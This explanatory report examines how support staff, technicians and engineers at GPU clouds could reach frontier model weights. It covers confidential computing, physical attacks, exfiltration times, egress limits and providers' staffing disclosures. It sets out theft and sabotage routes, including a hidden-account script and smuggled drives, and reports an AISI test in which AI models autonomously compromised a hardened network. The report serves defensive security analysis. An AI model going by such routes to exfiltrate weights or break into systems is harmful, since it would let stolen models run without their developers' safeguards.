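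The protection also covers the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server that lets staff control it remotely even when its main system is off. On an ordinary server, someone with access to the BMC can control nearly everything. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a GPU in confidential mode blocks all access to customer data through the BMC and reports only on the card's health. An operator can still cut the power or the network, which NVIDIA does not try to prevent.

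Yin and Wang found that customers using a multi-GPU server could not verify the provider's software that controls the links between NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, or the routes it sets for traffic between them. Customers therefore have to trust the provider for this part of the system, although a malicious operator might gain little from misdirecting the traffic because the GPUs encrypt it.

In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service for AI developers that rent whole servers. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says frontier developers can use it to run sensitive work on dedicated machines in other companies' clouds. NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies the environment itself, so it doesn't have to trust the cloud provider.

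### What the protection costs

Few developers would use confidential computing if it halved a GPU's output. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that a protected system achieves 98% of an unprotected system's performance. Two groups of researchers from confidential-computing companies have tested the performance of protected systems on Blackwell, the NVIDIA chip generation that includes the B200 and B300.

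Asad and Grunseid ran each job twice on the same server, once with the protection on and once with it off. Yin and Wang made similar comparisons on a B300 server, though many of their main results come from single runs. In the table, "serving" means using a finished model to answer requests.

| Test | Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s | Serving, well configured | About 1.5% |
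| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Serving, well configured | About 3%; 14% when answers are short |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Serving with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training at 16-bit precision | 10–13% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training at 8-bit precision | Each step took 24% longer |
| Yin and Wang, B300s | Serving | 13–27% |

Customers can achieve NVIDIA's figure for serving, but those who simply turn the protection on may lose far more performance. The calculations barely slow down. Most of the loss comes from moving data, because the virtual machine and the GPU have to encrypt whatever passes between them, and standard software sends many small messages. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing one setting. They also cut the time to load a large model in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds by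 rewriting the code that transfers it.

Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and encrypting that traffic takes time that better software cannot recover. Both groups tested only GPUs within a single server, while developers train frontier models on many thousands of GPUs in many servers. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks the usual shortcut for sending data directly between a GPU and the network. The data has to go through the main processor first, which could slow a large training run considerably.

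*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports almost no earlier public measurements beyond single GPUs of the older Hopper generation. Chugh's essay *GPU Confidential Computing* contrasts a 2024 study of serving, in which the slowdown stayed below 7% for most requests, with a 2025 study that found far larger slowdowns in training spread across several GPUs. The essay's title gives the range as "7% or 41x".

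NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to 72 GPUs in one rack. NVIDIA says it runs at close to normal speed, but a frontier training run needs many such racks. A developer can therefore protect a model it serves from one machine with a modest slowdown, but there is no published figure yet for how much protection would slow the training of its next model.

### The technician at the rack

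All these figures apply only if nobody tampers with the hardware. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the leading protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the latest attack as cheap and simple, though it also requires control of the server's operating system. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that criminals or spies had used the attack.

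The chipmakers do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position and said it did not plan to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News. In a white paper from two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design protects against "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's protection also depends on the Intel or AMD processor beside the GPU, so a customer cannot rely on the GPU if that processor is compromised.

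"Out of scope" means that the chipmakers expect the data center to keep attackers away from the machines. But customers buy confidential computing largely because they do not want to trust the data center's operators. It can protect against an engineer in Shanghai who has only a network connection. It does much less against remote-hands technicians inside the building or a government that can send its own people in, so the risk of physical attack depends on which country the servers are in.

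The attack that Schneier describes needs both physical access and control of the operating system, so a provider can make it harder by never giving one person both. That separation may be difficult in practice. Lambda, which rents out GPU servers, operates the BMC even on machines that a customer otherwise controls, because it needs the BMC to find and repair faults. A technician who can open the rack and log in to the BMC has physical access and may also be able to gain control of the operating system.

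### One repair under three regimes

The example of the 40 stalled servers shows how much these designs differ. In the first, the malicious engineer gives an escort a script with hidden commands that create an account for an outsider, and the escort pastes it in. An hour later, the outsider logs in to copy whatever the storage service can read.

In the second case, the engineer selects a restart command and lists the 40 servers. One colleague confirms that the servers have stalled, and another checks that the restart will proceed a few servers at a time. The engineer cannot add an account. The most promising attack is to add some healthy servers to the list, which would interrupt customers' work but reveal none of their data. A patient engineer might instead insist that the restart had failed and ask for an emergency login, so the provider needs to guard emergency logins more closely than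 the menu of commands.

In the third, nobody can log in to the servers. The engineer can ask for a machine to be restarted or taken out of service, and can see limited diagnostics that contain no customer data. An honest engineer may take longer to find an unusual fault with so little information, which can prolong an outage for customers.

| What the engineer tries to do | Pasted script | Fixed command with two approvals | No operator access |
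|---|---|---|---|
| Copy customers' data | Likely to succeed | Fails unless the command has a flaw | Fails if the design works as described |
| Leave an account for later | Likely to succeed | Fails unless the command has a flaw | Fails, as there are no logins to create |
| Interrupt customers' work | Easy, and possibly widespread | Limited to servers the approvers accept | Possible on a small scale |
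| Plant a flaw in the next release | Depends on code review | Depends on code review | Depends on code review |

The bottom row is the same throughout because the engineer can plant a flaw without touching the 40 servers. A provider with fixed commands or no operator access can reasonably let an untrusted engineer restart a server. It should be far more careful about letting that engineer write the restart command or review the code that restricts everyone else's access.

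## What could support staff reach on a GPU cloud that holds frontier weights?

Some support staff who repair storage servers on a GPU cloud could read the model weights stored there, although the repairs don't require it. Their access depends on which part of the cluster they work on and who holds the encryption keys. The servers might hold copies of a single model that a developer spent months training, whereas those on an ordinary cloud might hold the files of thousands of customers. A stolen copy of the model would run without the safeguards the developer puts around it.

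### The layers of a training cluster

The bottom layer is the building, with its power, cooling and locks. The building holds racks of servers. Each server usually has eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and a few fast drives. Every server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC) for remote control.

Several networks connect the servers. The fastest carries traffic between GPUs, which constantly exchange results during training. Another links the servers to storage and the outside world, and a separate management network reaches the BMCs. Many newer servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles network traffic. CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, says its DPUs run independently of the server's operating system, start the server over the network and enforce its security rules. A customer with a server to itself may therefore still depend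 on a computer inside it that the provider controls.

Shared storage holds the training data and saved copies of the model. The job scheduler is the layer above and assigns jobs to servers. The top layer is the customer's own software, including the training code.

### Who runs each layer

In a managed cluster, the provider runs nearly everything below the customer's software. CoreWeave maintains the servers, network, storage, drivers and the systems that control the cluster, and the customer manages what it runs on them. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides responsibilities similarly, but Crusoe's customers decide when to install updates on their servers.

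In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole servers and installs its own software. Computer Weekly reports that Oracle advertises putting "zero software" on such machines. The provider still looks after the hardware and usually the network. Lambda, as noted earlier, also keeps control of the BMC.

The third arrangement is a dedicated site, a whole data center used by one customer. The customer may rent the machines, or own them and pay another firm to house and repair them. OpenAI kept all its own servers with Cirrascale, a hosting company, before moving to Microsoft Azure, according to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' review of GPU clouds. A dedicated site removes the risk from other customers, but somebody still has to replace broken parts. *ClusterMAX 2.0* adds that the customer still needs to separate its own users, who may include interns, consultants and academic partners.

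The table gives the usual division, though contracts vary, especially for dedicated sites.

| Layer | Managed cluster | Bare-metal rental | Dedicated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Provider | Provider | Provider or hosting firm |
| Servers and BMCs | Provider | Provider, sometimes with customer access | Either, with the provider or host doing physical repairs |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Either |
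| Shared storage | Provider | Either | Either |
| Operating system and drivers | Provider, with some customer choice | Customer | Usually customer |
| Job scheduler | Provider | Customer | Usually customer |
| Training code and data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

### Where the weights are

During training, the weights are in the GPUs' memory. A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so the software gives each GPU a slice. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, based on work at Meta, in which several thousand GPUs together hold one full copy and several such groups train in parallel. A technician who stole a single GPU would get nothing useful, because its memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

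The job also regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training after a failure. NVIDIA says it is standard practice to save one every 30 minutes. In its example, each checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is 782 GB, which adds up to 1.13 million GB a month if the developer keeps them all. Most of a checkpoint is optimizer state, the running averages that the training software uses to decide how to adjust each parameter.

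Developers traditionally save checkpoints to shared storage, but reloading them from there is slow, so they increasingly keep copies closer to the GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes spreading backups across machines so that one failure cannot destroy them all. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that when a job restarts, the system may copy hundreds of gigabytes per GPU, including checkpoints, to a server's local drives or memory. These methods save expensive GPU time but put pieces of the model in more places.

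After training, the developer exports a much smaller file with just the weights, since serving the model doesn't require the optimizer state. Training spreads one copy of the model over thousands of GPUs, but a single server or a small group of servers may hold a full copy for serving. A popular model needs many such copies, often in several data centers. Nanos and colleagues describe how serving systems can suddenly start loading huge weight files when demand rises. To speed up loading, CoreWeave caches files on the local drives of every GPU server.

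CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle* seems to contradict this, describing the company's servers as "stateless entities, without any local data storage". That phrase may mean only that the servers reload their configuration each time they start. A security reviewer should still ask about the cache, because a technician who removes a drive could be removing part of a model.

### Which jobs come near readable weights

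Encryption protects weights on a drive and can protect them on a network. But a GPU normally has to work with decrypted weights, so someone with full control of a running server can usually read them unless the developer uses confidential computing. The table shows how close each role could typically get to the weights, assuming no extra restrictions on operator access.

| Role | What the job involves | Could this person read the weights? |
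|---|---|---|
| First-line support agent | Tickets and some logs | Not normally, unless the customer shares a login or sends files |
| Data center technician | Servers, drives and cables | From a drive, if it is unencrypted or the key is available |
| Hardware engineer | BMCs and firmware | Possibly, through control of the server |
| Network engineer | Switches and DPUs | Possibly, if traffic is unencrypted |
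| Storage engineer | The systems that hold checkpoints and weight files | Yes, if the provider controls the keys |
| Cluster engineer | Scheduler, operating system and drivers | Usually, on a managed cluster |

Of these roles, the cluster engineer has the most access, because they manage the scheduler, which controls what every server runs, and the drivers, which run directly beneath the customer's software. If the developer rents bare-metal servers, its own staff have to do most of this work instead of the provider's, though a hardware engineer at the provider may still control the BMCs.

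Support staff's ability to read stored weights depends more on whether they can use the decryption keys than on their job title. A storage engineer can move an encrypted checkpoint between servers without being able to run the model, but encryption doesn't protect the weights from an engineer who can also use the decryption key. CoreWeave limits its employees' access to customer data to "critical operations", which implies that some employees can have such access.

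The technician is the only role in the table that has to be in the building. The others can mostly work from another country, including the storage and cluster engineers who come closest to readable weights. A provider could staff a data center in Texas entirely with local technicians and still give offshore staff far more access to the model than those technicians have.

### A broken machine every few hours

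Training a frontier model keeps thousands of servers running near full capacity for months, and a fault in one can stop the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs in 2024, or about one every three hours.

Salpekar and colleagues report a more recent rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. That is roughly 40% lower than the Llama 3 rate, which was about 3.8 assuming eight GPUs per server. But the newer job used twice as many GPUs, so it was still interrupted about nine times a day, or every two and a half hours.

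The same researchers expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes. This may be pessimistic, since scaling up the rate from their smaller job gives about one every 50 minutes, and *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. Even one every 50 minutes would mean almost 30 failures a day.

Most interruptions do not need a technician, because software can often restart the job or reboot the server, and many faults are not in the hardware. Wan and colleagues' system at ByteDance identified about 44,000 failures in three months across a large number of jobs, including failures caused by full disks and overloaded processors. IBM's experience, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), may be a better guide to the amount of physical work. Its AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that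 rate applied to 4,000 servers, 80 to 200 would break every month.

The customer may see little of these repairs. CoreWeave's software automatically removes a failing server from the customer's cluster and replaces it. The failed server then goes to CoreWeave's engineers or, if necessary, to the vendor. CoreWeave says customers "don't interact" with servers at that stage. Even a developer that monitors its own cluster closely may therefore be unable to see what happens to a server that held part of its model an hour earlier.

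### Failed drives and returned parts

A faulty GPU or memory module is fairly safe to send away because it loses its data without power, but a faulty drive keeps its data. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 30 of 678 interruptions to drives. At nine interruptions a day, the 678 would cover about two and a half months, so a drive stopped the job roughly every two or three days. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers also found drive failures in the category for devices attached to the server's internal connections. ByteDance recorded only 47 disk faults in three months across all its training jobs, so the rate varies.

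A firmware bug at Meta switched some drives to read-only mode. The job could no longer use those drives, so someone would have to repair or replace them. But it may be impossible to overwrite the old data on a read-only drive, even though someone could still read it.

Routine wiping may miss the drives that most need it, because it works only on drives that still accept commands. Oracle promises in its *Cloud Compute FAQ* to securely wipe the local drives of storage-optimized machines when a customer gives them up. If a drive no longer accepts commands, the provider has to destroy it, or rely on encryption and make sure the key does not leave with the drive. The key is a particular concern when a whole server goes back to the vendor, since some servers store the key to their own drives so that they can start without human help.

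Used parts also return to data centers. Amazon says AWS takes apart retired racks and tests components, including GPUs and memory modules, for reuse. CoreWeave installs new firmware on the GPUs, BMC and other components of refurbished servers, then tests the servers for a day. Oracle wipes and reinstalls a server's firmware before each new customer uses it. Reinstalling firmware is a sensible precaution against tampering while a server was away, because a server with an added back door could easily pass stress tests, which are designed to find faulty hardware. The repair firm may be in another country, and a ban on offshore support staff would not necessarily cover its employees.

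### How long it takes to copy a trillion parameters

Model weights are much larger than typical stolen documents, which gives the developer some protection. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can still copy it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes.

A checkpoint of the same model might need 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working weights, four for a more precise copy and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. Developers use different formats. NVIDIA's example comes to about 12 bytes, and Lockwood, who writes about supercomputer storage, suggests assuming 16.

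| Speed of connection | Weights only, 1 TB | Full checkpoint, 14 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 13 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 3.5 years |

The right-hand column is less reassuring than it looks, because someone who wants to run the model without resuming its training needs only the working weights. In this example they take up 2 TB of the checkpoint, so copying them would take twice as long as the middle column shows.

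Developers limit outgoing traffic so that stealing weights takes longer. In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It hopes eventually to make the limits low enough that an attacker would struggle to remove the weights before being caught, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". A limit of 100 megabits per second gives the security team most of a day to notice a theft that might otherwise be over in minutes. This only helps if someone is monitoring the alerts, because the transfer could finish over a holiday weekend before anyone looks.

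Limits on outbound data are harder to set on a cluster that serves users, because it has to send them answers. If the cluster sends out 1 TB of text a day, an average of about 93 megabits per second, the limit has to be well above that average to allow for busy times. A thief who added a tenth to the normal traffic would have 1 TB of weights in ten days, and a security team could easily mistake the 10% rise for an increase in usage.

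Developers also have legitimate reasons to send whole models out of a data center. Lambda says it is rarely a frontier customer's only provider, and a developer that serves a model from several clouds has to copy the weights to each. These transfers need an exception to the limit, and anyone who can approve an exception can also misuse one. On a managed cluster, the provider's network engineers may be able to change the limit itself, so the limit is a weaker constraint on them than on a support agent or an outside hacker.

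Network limits don't apply to data carried out of the building on a drive. A technician who leaves with a full 4 TB drive and gets home in half an hour has moved data at about 18 gigabits per second, faster than any connection in the table. The drive holds the whole model if someone has copied the complete weight file onto it, but a drive taken from one server in a cluster may hold only fragments. Preventing this kind of theft depends on encryption, searches at the door and an accurate count of the drives.

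### Stealing a model and spoiling one

In the Defense Department's clouds, the valuable information was spread over many systems and changed daily. A spy who copied one agency's email would want to return for newer messages, and each visit risked detection. Investigators who found the spy's account could close it and protect information added later.

A frontier model is a much more compact target, because one successful copy of the weights may give the thief everything they wanted. Closing the account afterward does not get the file back. The copy loses value as better models appear, so a thief who needs 93 days may end up with an outdated model. But the developer cannot rely on that for protection, since an older model can still be useful or dangerous.

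A foreign government might also want to sabotage a rival's work by slowing its training, damaging the resulting model or planting hidden behavior in it. Deliberate delays would be easy to disguise, at least for a while, on a cluster that already stops nine times a day.

Accidental errors suggest how hard subtler damage would be to find. A defective chip sometimes produces wrong results without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed it for six interruptions during the Llama 3 run, and that Google estimated it happened every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. Wan and colleagues explain that when servers combine their work, one server's bad result can spread to all the others, which hides its source. The team needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible for one such fault.

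In Meta's newer job, numerical errors on seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and engineers took between several hours and several days to trace the causes. In one case, the values of 32 parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and Salpekar and colleagues traced the problem to a faulty server. A careful saboteur would avoid such a conspicuous change.

Support staff may struggle to do more damage to a model than random errors would. Small random errors may have little effect, and planting a particular behavior probably requires changing the training data or code, which most hardware staff have no reason to touch. Storage and cluster engineers are better placed to make such changes. In October 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that attacks through training data may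 be easier than people had believed.

Developers also have better ways to recover from sabotage than from theft. They can run the same calculation twice on suspect servers and compare the results, as Meta does. If they find damage, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain, though this takes time and money. Meta also deliberately introduced about 1,500 failures that made training jobs hang, and its diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. A saboteur who kept stalling jobs from the same few machines would therefore leave evidence, but someone who altered the data once, months before anyone tested the finished model, might not.

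For a developer, theft of the weights by support staff is a more urgent risk than sabotage, because it can take only minutes and can't be undone. Sabotage deserves more attention on a managed cluster, where the provider's engineers can change the software that training depends on.

### When a small foothold is enough

All of this assumes that a person's role limits what they can reach. A support agent who sees only tickets is a minor risk if it takes a team of expert hackers to gain control of the cluster from that account. AI may be making that expertise much easier to obtain.

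In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a test in a simulated company network, which AISI had hardened and had not deliberately left a way into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

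The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The simulated company was also not a GPU cloud. A provider with alert defenders and a well-isolated management network should be much harder to break into, though nobody has published a comparable test of one.

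Even so, a provider can no longer treat an account as harmless just because its owner lacks the skill to go further. An attacker with a capable model might get further than the hackers who took over the Okta contractor's computer, and could try it against many support accounts for a few hundred dollars each. The safeguards that AISI switched off would hinder an attacker who used OpenAI's public service, but would do little to stop one who had stolen the weights and was running the model on their own machines.

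## Do GPU clouds say who supports them, and from where?

A developer that rents GPUs usually puts copies of its model on other companies' machines, so GPU providers' announcements give a rough idea of who holds frontier models. In CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the chief executive counts nine of the "leading ten model providers" among its customers but doesn't name them or explain the ranking. CoreWeave's $66.8 billion backlog of contracted revenue at the end of 2025 suggests that many customers want it for more than small experiments, though a developer could still keep its best model elsewhere. The company also says large AI labs use its network to connect the systems that serve their models from several clouds.

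Nebius, a Dutch GPU cloud, is a smaller but growing host. In July 2026 the AI developer Reflection signed a $1 billion deal with Nebius for NVIDIA's newest chips, according to Constantin's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026). Reflection develops open models, whose weights anyone can download after release, so stealing the weights would matter mainly before then. LeMagIT's *Data centers, entraînement, inférence, agents IA* (2026) reports that customers have mainly used Nebius to train models, so its storage probably holds many checkpoints of unreleased models.

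### Nebius after Yandex

Nebius' parent company used to own Yandex, Russia's largest search engine. It sold all its Russian businesses in 2024 and kept a cloud business, a data center in Finland and several smaller ventures. In 2025 Nebius said it had no staff, customers, suppliers or partners in Russia, and that it had reviewed its operations, staffing and technology to make sure no connections remained. It warned investors that some customers might still take longer to vet the company because of its past.

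The sale means that Nebius' engineers are not in Russia, but their backgrounds are less clear. The company describes its team as having worked together for over a decade, so many of them joined before the split. The US defense act's ban covers Russia and three other countries. If the ban depends on citizenship rather than location, it would affect any engineers who are still Russian citizens. Nebius reports that its workforce includes 72 nationalities, but not how many people hold each one or what they work on. There is no public evidence that anyone has put pressure on its staff.

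Nebius' *2025 Sustainability Report* gives the group's headcount at the end of that year as 1,542, with 590 employees in the Netherlands and 353 in the United States (up from 190 a year earlier). Nebius reports the remaining 599, the largest group, as "other", which includes remote workers. Germany and Israel each had more than 50 employees, but Nebius left out their figures "for simplification", though it had reported 190 people in Israel a year earlier. It plans to report each country separately in future.

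Even with a full breakdown by country, readers would learn little about privileged access. Of the 1,542 employees, 478 worked for other parts of the group, including a self-driving car developer and an online school. Nebius counts 63% of the workforce as technical, but that category includes product managers and data analysts. An engineer in Tel Aviv might maintain GPU servers in New Jersey or work on software for delivery robots.

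### Seven countries on a support list

Nebius gives better evidence in its published list of subprocessors, the other companies it uses to handle personal data for its customers. European privacy law requires it to tell customers who these companies are. The list, last updated in March 2026, names group companies that provide maintenance and support in seven countries: the United States, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and Serbia.

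Nebius also specifies which customers some of these companies serve. A developer that signs a contract with Nebius Inc., the American company, may get maintenance and support from the Dutch company and an Israeli one. Nebius doesn't limit the Czech, German, British and Serbian companies to particular customers, so people in Prague or Belgrade could help support an American developer's servers in the United States.

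In March 2025, when the company was smaller, its list named support companies in Schiphol, Prague, Belgrade, Berlin and Tel Aviv, but none in the United States (Nebius, 2025). This shows that offices in Europe and Israel were already part of the support operation. Nebius may not have supported its first American servers entirely from abroad, however, because the company that signs a customer's contract is not a subprocessor for that customer, so the list would leave it out.

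Changes to the Serbian entries show how easily a customer could misread the list. In October 2025 Nebius added a Belgrade company called EdTech Plus Tech, and the following March it removed Nebius RDC, the Belgrade company already listed. Someone scanning for the Nebius name might have concluded that Nebius no longer used support staff in Serbia. Customers can sign up for notices, but only about new third-party subprocessors, which would not include another company in Nebius's own group.

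The list also need only include companies that Nebius engages to handle customers' personal data, which is how its data processing terms define subprocessors. Model weights are not personal data in the ordinary sense, so a company could repair servers full of weights without having to appear on the list. A company that does appear might handle only support tickets that contain customers' names.

Nebius keeps a separate list for Token Factory, its service for running finished models, and updated that list in August 2026 (Nebius, 2026). An earlier copy also names maintenance and support companies in Israel, the Czech Republic, Germany, the United Kingdom and Serbia. The same offices therefore appear to support both training and running models, though the lists don't show whether the same people do both.

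### Who covers the American night?

Nebius advertises 24-hour support. When it is 3 a.m. in New Jersey, where Nebius has built a large data center, it is 9 a.m. at its offices in Amsterdam, Prague and Belgrade. Engineers there could plausibly cover the American night, but this is an inference from the office locations. Nebius could also pay engineers in the United States to work night shifts.

Job advertisements offer some clues. One from Nebius is for a service delivery manager in Amsterdam to support "strategic hyperscale customers" renting bare-metal servers. The manager coordinates the data center, network and hardware teams and is responsible for keeping the service reliable. The manager would probably know a lot about a large customer's cluster, including which servers had failed and when, but could do the job without a login to any server. The advertisement doesn't specify where the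 clusters are.

Automation reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for staff at night. Nebius reports that in the second quarter of 2025 its clusters of 3,000 GPUs ran for an average of 56.6 hours between failures, or about three failures a week. It reports an average recovery time of 12 minutes across most of its installations. Software must be handling most of those recoveries, but the person who later repairs the failed server could be in another country if the repair can be done remotely.

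Nebius says more about how it controls access than about who has it. According to its sustainability report, staff need multi-factor authentication and get only the permissions their role requires, and the company logs "key operations". Customers can choose where Nebius stores and processes their data, and can supply their own encryption keys. But they manage those keys through a service Nebius runs, so supplying a key does not by itself prevent Nebius' engineers from using it.

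In 2024, Nebius' *Key security principles* promised to tell customers who could access their data and when. A customer could reasonably expect that to include the country. Nebius could also keep the promise by naming only a role, such as "storage engineer", which would be useful but wouldn't tell the customer where that person was. Nebius' more recent statement on "AI sovereignty" defines the term partly as control over who can access data, but the choices it describes are about where the data and machines are.

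### Other providers' lists

At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had 43 data centers in six countries, all in North America and Europe, up from ten two years earlier. Many of the technicians at the newer sites must therefore be fairly recent hires, and CoreWeave runs an apprenticeship program for people early in their careers. The company says it is increasingly building sites from the ground up to gain more control. At sites that belong to other companies, the landlord's staff may handle power, cooling and some work at the rack.

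CoreWeave's monitoring software can fix a fault automatically or send it straight to "CoreWeave experts". This appeals to customers who don't want to diagnose faults themselves, but they may not get to choose which expert responds. In its description of the software, CoreWeave doesn't say where these experts work. Customers can send the software's audit records to their own security systems. Those records would help customers find out where support comes from if they showed what CoreWeave's engineers did and where they logged in from.

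Among the larger clouds, Google is fairly specific about contractors. Google Cloud's list of subprocessors names Accenture as a provider of technical support for all its services in all regions. Accenture does this work in Bulgaria, Canada, India, Israel, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Romania and the United States. Google Cloud says that resolving a support ticket is the most common reason its personnel request access to a customer's data.

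Google also lists contractors who monitor and troubleshoot the environment where it stores some customers' data. It says they "do not require access to Customer Data" for this work, which is weaker than saying they cannot get access.

The table lists what four providers have stated and the conclusions a reader might draw too quickly from those statements. The Microsoft figures come from the 2024 lists described earlier.

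| Provider | What it states | What this does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Group companies in seven countries provide maintenance and support | That staff in all seven can log in to GPU servers |
| CoreWeave | It has data centers in six countries and sends some faults to its own experts | That the expert is in the same country as the server |
| Google Cloud | Accenture provides technical support from ten countries | That Accenture's staff can open customers' files |
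| Microsoft | Employees in over 100 countries and contract staff in 57 may need limited remote access to data | That staff in all these countries work on GPU clusters |

A long list of support countries can reflect fuller disclosure as much as higher risk. Microsoft names far more countries than Nebius, but it also has many more employees and products, and a provider that published nothing would look safer than either by this measure. The lists are most useful for ruling out false assumptions, such as that a cluster in Texas is supported only from Texas, and much less useful for comparing the risk of two providers.

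### What AWS, Google and Oracle promised the government

AWS, Google and Oracle gave ProPublica similar-sounding assurances about federal work in July 2025, but they used different criteria. AWS ruled out "personnel in China", so its statement doesn't exclude a Chinese citizen working for it in Dublin. Oracle's phrase "any Chinese support" could refer to the engineer's location, citizenship or employer. Google's promise to meet the government's own staffing requirements is the broadest, but it depends on what the government requires for each system.

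None of the three companies mentioned commercial customers. An AI developer's GPU rental from AWS is not a federal contract just because the Pentagon is also an AWS customer. Google's statement about its government systems and its list of the ten countries from which Accenture provides support can both be accurate, because they cover different customers.

The gap is a problem for a developer that sells the same model to government and the public. A copy in a government cloud may be supported only by screened Americans, while an identical copy in a commercial region is supported by staff on several continents. Harry Coker, the former national cyber director, warned ProPublica that spies could use what they learned in Microsoft's cloud for civilian agencies to "swim upstream" to more sensitive systems. Spies who wanted model weights might not need to go that far, because they could steal the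 same weights from the commercial region.

Commercial customers can sometimes buy a restriction like the one the government gets. According to Google Cloud, customers who choose certain Assured Workloads packages can limit which contractors provide technical support, based on location. Accenture offers such support from the United States and Israel, and from Romania for the European Union. A developer that has never asked for this restriction may not have it.

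### The technicians in Mäntsälä

Limiting physical access to US citizens is harder when the servers are abroad. CoreWeave is an American company, but its European data centers need people who can reach a failed server quickly, and most of those people probably live nearby. A citizenship rule would exclude nearly all of them. CoreWeave could fly Americans in for each repair, but servers in a large cluster fail so often that this would be slow and very expensive.

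Nebius' data center in Mäntsälä, Finland, shows what a provider may publish about such a site. It used about 11 megawatts on average in 2025, which is small by the standards of frontier training, but Nebius owns the building and has run it for years. An American developer that rented servers there would depend on Finnish technicians just as it would depend on Texan ones in Texas.

Nebius says it controls entry to its main sites with layers of security that may include guards, card and PIN or biometric readers, and mantraps (pairs of doors that don't open at the same time). In a 2024 description of its security measures, it said that guests and staff who did not permanently work at a data center needed advance permission. It also said that cameras continuously covered the racks and that it kept the recordings for at least a month. Nebius says in its data center privacy notice that its entry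 records can show whether a visitor is an employee, contractor, vendor or guest, and the purpose of the visit.

These measures are good at keeping strangers out, and they would help an investigator identify who opened a rack last week. They are less effective against a technician who works there permanently, who already has permission to enter and a reason to open racks. The recordings may also be deleted too soon. If a technician removed a drive in March and the developer discovered the theft in June, the entry log might still exist but the video might be gone.

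Nebius doesn't publish how many contractors entered the building last month or which racks they worked on, though it knows or could work out both. It may have good security reasons for this, but a developer negotiating a large contract could ask for the information privately.

When a GPU cloud rents data center space, the landlord's staff may also handle its servers. Nebius rents space in France, Iceland and Missouri, and data center landlords often provide remote hands to their tenants. Nebius does not name its landlords on its subprocessor list, presumably because they do not process personal data for it. It also depends on them for some records. According to its sustainability report, Nebius could not report how much waste its French and Missouri sites produced in 2025 because it lacked data from the rented facilities. It may well get better security records, which matter more, but those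 also have to come from the landlords.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors check

Providers often answer questions about security with certificates. Nebius has six for ISO international standards, including ISO 27001, and a SOC 2 Type II report. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working system for identifying and managing risks to its information. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, as Nebius describes it, an outside firm evaluates whether the company's controls are well designed and worked over a set period. The criteria include security, availability and confidentiality.

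To test a control on privileged access, an auditor might pick 25 occasions when engineers received it. The auditor would check that a manager had approved each request and that the company removed the access when someone left. These tests are valuable because careless companies fail them, but neither standard requires staff to be in a particular country or hold a particular citizenship. A company can therefore pass both audits with support staff almost anywhere. Government assessors likewise accepted Microsoft's account of its escorts, which did not mention engineers in China.

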